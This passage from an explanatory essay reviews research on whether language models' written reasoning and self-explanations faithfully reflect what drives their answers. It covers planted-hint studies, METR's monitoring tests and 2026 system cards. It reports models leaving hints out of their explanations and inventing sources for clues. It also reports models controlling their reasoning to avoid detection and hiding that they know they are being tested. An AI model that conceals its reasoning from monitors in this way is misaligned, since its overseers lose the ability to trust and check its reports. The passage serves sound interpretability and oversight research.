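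Chen and colleagues also studied the effect of further training. Rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement was modest and leveled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints, they still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Training had changed how the models reached their answers but left their explanations much the same, so explanations can drift from a program's behavior even when no explanation text is stored.

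### How much the rates vary

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were both released in early 2025. Young tested twelve models with public weights, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of those runs.

The reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. A model's family and training method predicted how often its reasoning did so better than its size did. Across all the models, the reasoning acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 35.5% of those in a category called consistency.

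These figures depend on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the opinion hints, two of the methods agreed little more often than chance. Young's 89.9% and Chen and colleagues' 39% therefore do not establish that DeepSeek's models became more than twice as faithful.

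Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and systematically keep it out of the answer. Length may account for some of the gap, since final answers are usually much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer gets a much less complete explanation than the model wrote.

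The type of hint can greatly affect whether a model acknowledges using it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so a single faithfulness score would not accurately describe its behavior with either type.

Researchers also disagree about what it proves when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. This is right in some cases. If a hint, such as a professor's opinion, prompts a model to reconsider option A, and the model then finds a sound argument that decides its answer, reasoning that contains only the argument is incomplete but true. If the professor's opinion decided the answer, the same reasoning presents the wrong factor as decisive. The basic hint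 test counts both cases as failures.

Models also give unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, with nothing planted in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for this partly by comparing answers that contradict each other. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A. If it supports each answer with a different line of argument, something other than those arguments probably led it to say yes. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but still failed some.

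### When the model needs to write things down

The hints in these experiments are easy to use. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing a word about it, just as it can add 36 and 59. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that written reasoning should be more revealing when a model needs it to do the task. METR tested this with 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of the harder ones was a programmer's note that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a Latin phrase. To use it, a model has to count the phrase's 54 characters and add them to get 4,056.

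METR gave the clues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, along with mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than one of four options, so a lucky guess was unlikely and a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. METR also measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing anything first. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard to solve this way. METR found only three of these runs in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps for solving the clue nor mentioned it.

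This result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 came in a dream, then works out 16 and 23. This counts as faithful because all the steps are there, even though the source is invented. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. So written reasoning seems trustworthy about the steps a model needs to write out, but much less so about where the model got its starting point, which a physician would also want to know.

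METR was mainly interested in whether a model's reasoning helps people monitor it, and reasoning can be useful for this even when it is false. A second model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR took the rather artificial step of writing a prompt that made the models use them. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues unusually often.

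### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In other tests, Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. It takes this as a sign that the problem may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits METR's argument.

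Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, similarly reports that the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In June, Anthropic had reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, showed significant rates of awareness that it was being tested and did not always put this into words.

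The more control a model has over its reasoning, the weaker the case for treating that reasoning as an explanation. MYCIN had no control over what went into its execution trace, but a model that can adjust its reasoning to suit an instruction can produce different accounts of the same decision.

In interviews about its own circumstances, Mythos 5.1 most often expressed concern about the validity of its self-reports, because it might answer positively only as a result of its training. This doubt is sensible, but it is also a self-report, so training may have produced it too.

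### Training models to describe themselves

If ordinary training doesn't tie explanations to the calculations behind the answers, developers could add training that does. *Position* (2026) sorts such self-descriptions into those about a model's internal mechanisms, its behavior, its uncertainty ("my accuracy on math questions is about 70%") and the effect of training on its weights. For each kind, researchers need a way to find the right answer without asking the model.

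Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used established methods for examining networks. In one task, they took a pattern of internal activity and found which texts triggered it. If the pattern appeared at the words Tokyo, NYC and Paris, the right description would be "city names". They trained several models to produce such descriptions for patterns inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on new patterns:

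| Source of the description | Match with a reference description (out of 100) | Success at predicting new kinds of activity (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its close relative, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |
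| Description of the most similar known pattern | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Training clearly helps, but 76.2 does not mean that 76% of the descriptions are true, because another language model assigned the scores in that column. That model agreed with human judges about 81% of the time. The reference descriptions are imperfect too, and on one measure they predicted the patterns' activity slightly less well than the trained model's descriptions did.

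Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, meaning it can use information about itself that an outsider lacks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for results like these: a model already represents information in its own internal format, while a different model has to learn to translate it. The table supports this explanation, since the close relative did as well as the model itself. The larger relative scored only 63.9 until the researchers gave it a better translation step.

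Another way to check a self-description is to change the prompt and see what happens. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd behavior in ordinary use and runs such experiments on it. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
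}
```

Gemma gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, although the function returns values from 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. The misleading names were evidently an important cause, so a good explanation would have mentioned them.

Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of these experiments to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behavior. The models improved substantially, even on planted hints, which had not been part of the training. They were nearly as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the conversation.

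Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger of two models became better at recognizing when a hint had influenced it, with accuracy rising from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller one did not improve. When the explanations were about other behavior, they helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These results are discouraging because users mostly want full explanations.

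The researchers also trained two models on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no evidence of privileged access. A model's self-description can evidently be accurate because the model has learned facts about its behavior, much as an outside observer would. Those facts may become outdated when its behavior changes.

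### Whether the descriptions survive further training

Training a model to describe itself can make the description out of date, because the training also changes the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Introspective Coupling*. At first, a model answers A with a hint and B without it, so the researchers train it to say that removing the hint would change its answer from A to B. By the end of training, it answers B either way. If it has only memorized the explanation, the explanation is now false, just as canned text becomes false when a program changes and nobody updates the text.

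*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) warns that training a model to describe itself can also change its behavior, which can make its self-knowledge look better than it is. Researchers who compare the trained model's self-reports with its old behavior may give it credit for describing a model that no longer exists, so they need to test its behavior again after training. In one of the paper's tests, self-reports became more accurate partly because training had made the model behave more like other models, and so easier to predict without consulting it. Some improvement remained after allowing for this, but it didn't carry over consistently to other kinds of behavior.

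Guo and colleagues tested the behavior again and got a more encouraging result. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behavior while penalizing it for changing that behavior, which still changed somewhat. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behavior 79% of the time for planted hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals, even though nobody had given it examples of the new behavior. Without the penalty, the model's behavior changed more, and its explanations fitted the old behavior better than the new.

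They also tested whether the answer and explanation were connected inside the model, by copying internal activity from one question into another and measuring how both changed. Changes that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is more direct evidence than accuracy alone that an explanation depends on what produced the answer. The test covered only the planted-hint task, where the explanation is a prediction of what would happen without the hint.

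The coupling needs training examples that are mostly right about the model as it currently behaves. When the researchers replaced some of the correct explanations with random wrong ones, the coupling persisted when at least 70% were correct but collapsed at 60%. Yet it also persisted when all the examples described a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose correct explanations matched Qwen's only 53% of the time, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Perhaps Llama's explanations did less damage because they were systematically wrong, but the paper doesn't settle this, and another of its experiments is also evidence against a simple threshold.

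To test whether explanations would still match a model's answers after those answers were deliberately changed, Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions during the same training. Although they gave it no examples of explanations for these questions, it correctly predicted how removing a hint would change its answers 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time on nonsense questions it had never seen. A copy that hadn't learned the nonsense answers did no better than chance. The model's explanations also matched its changed answers when the researchers mixed in more realistic material, such as real conversations with users and warm, empathetic replies that make a model more inclined to agree.

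*Introspection Adapters* (2026) keeps the ability to explain separate from the model that changes. The researchers make many versions of one model, each with a different known behavior, and train a single add-on to report the behavior of whichever version they attach it to. The add-on is meant to work on versions it has not seen, so a developer could attach it again after training the model further. It sometimes reports behavior the model doesn't have, and the researchers added a second round of training to reduce this.

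Guo and colleagues trained the model to explain its behavior while also changing that behavior through training. A hospital that buys a finished model and later trains it on its own records would be leaving out the training in explanation. To check whether the explanations still fit, the hospital would have to change some prompts and compare the model's predictions of its own behavior with how it responds.
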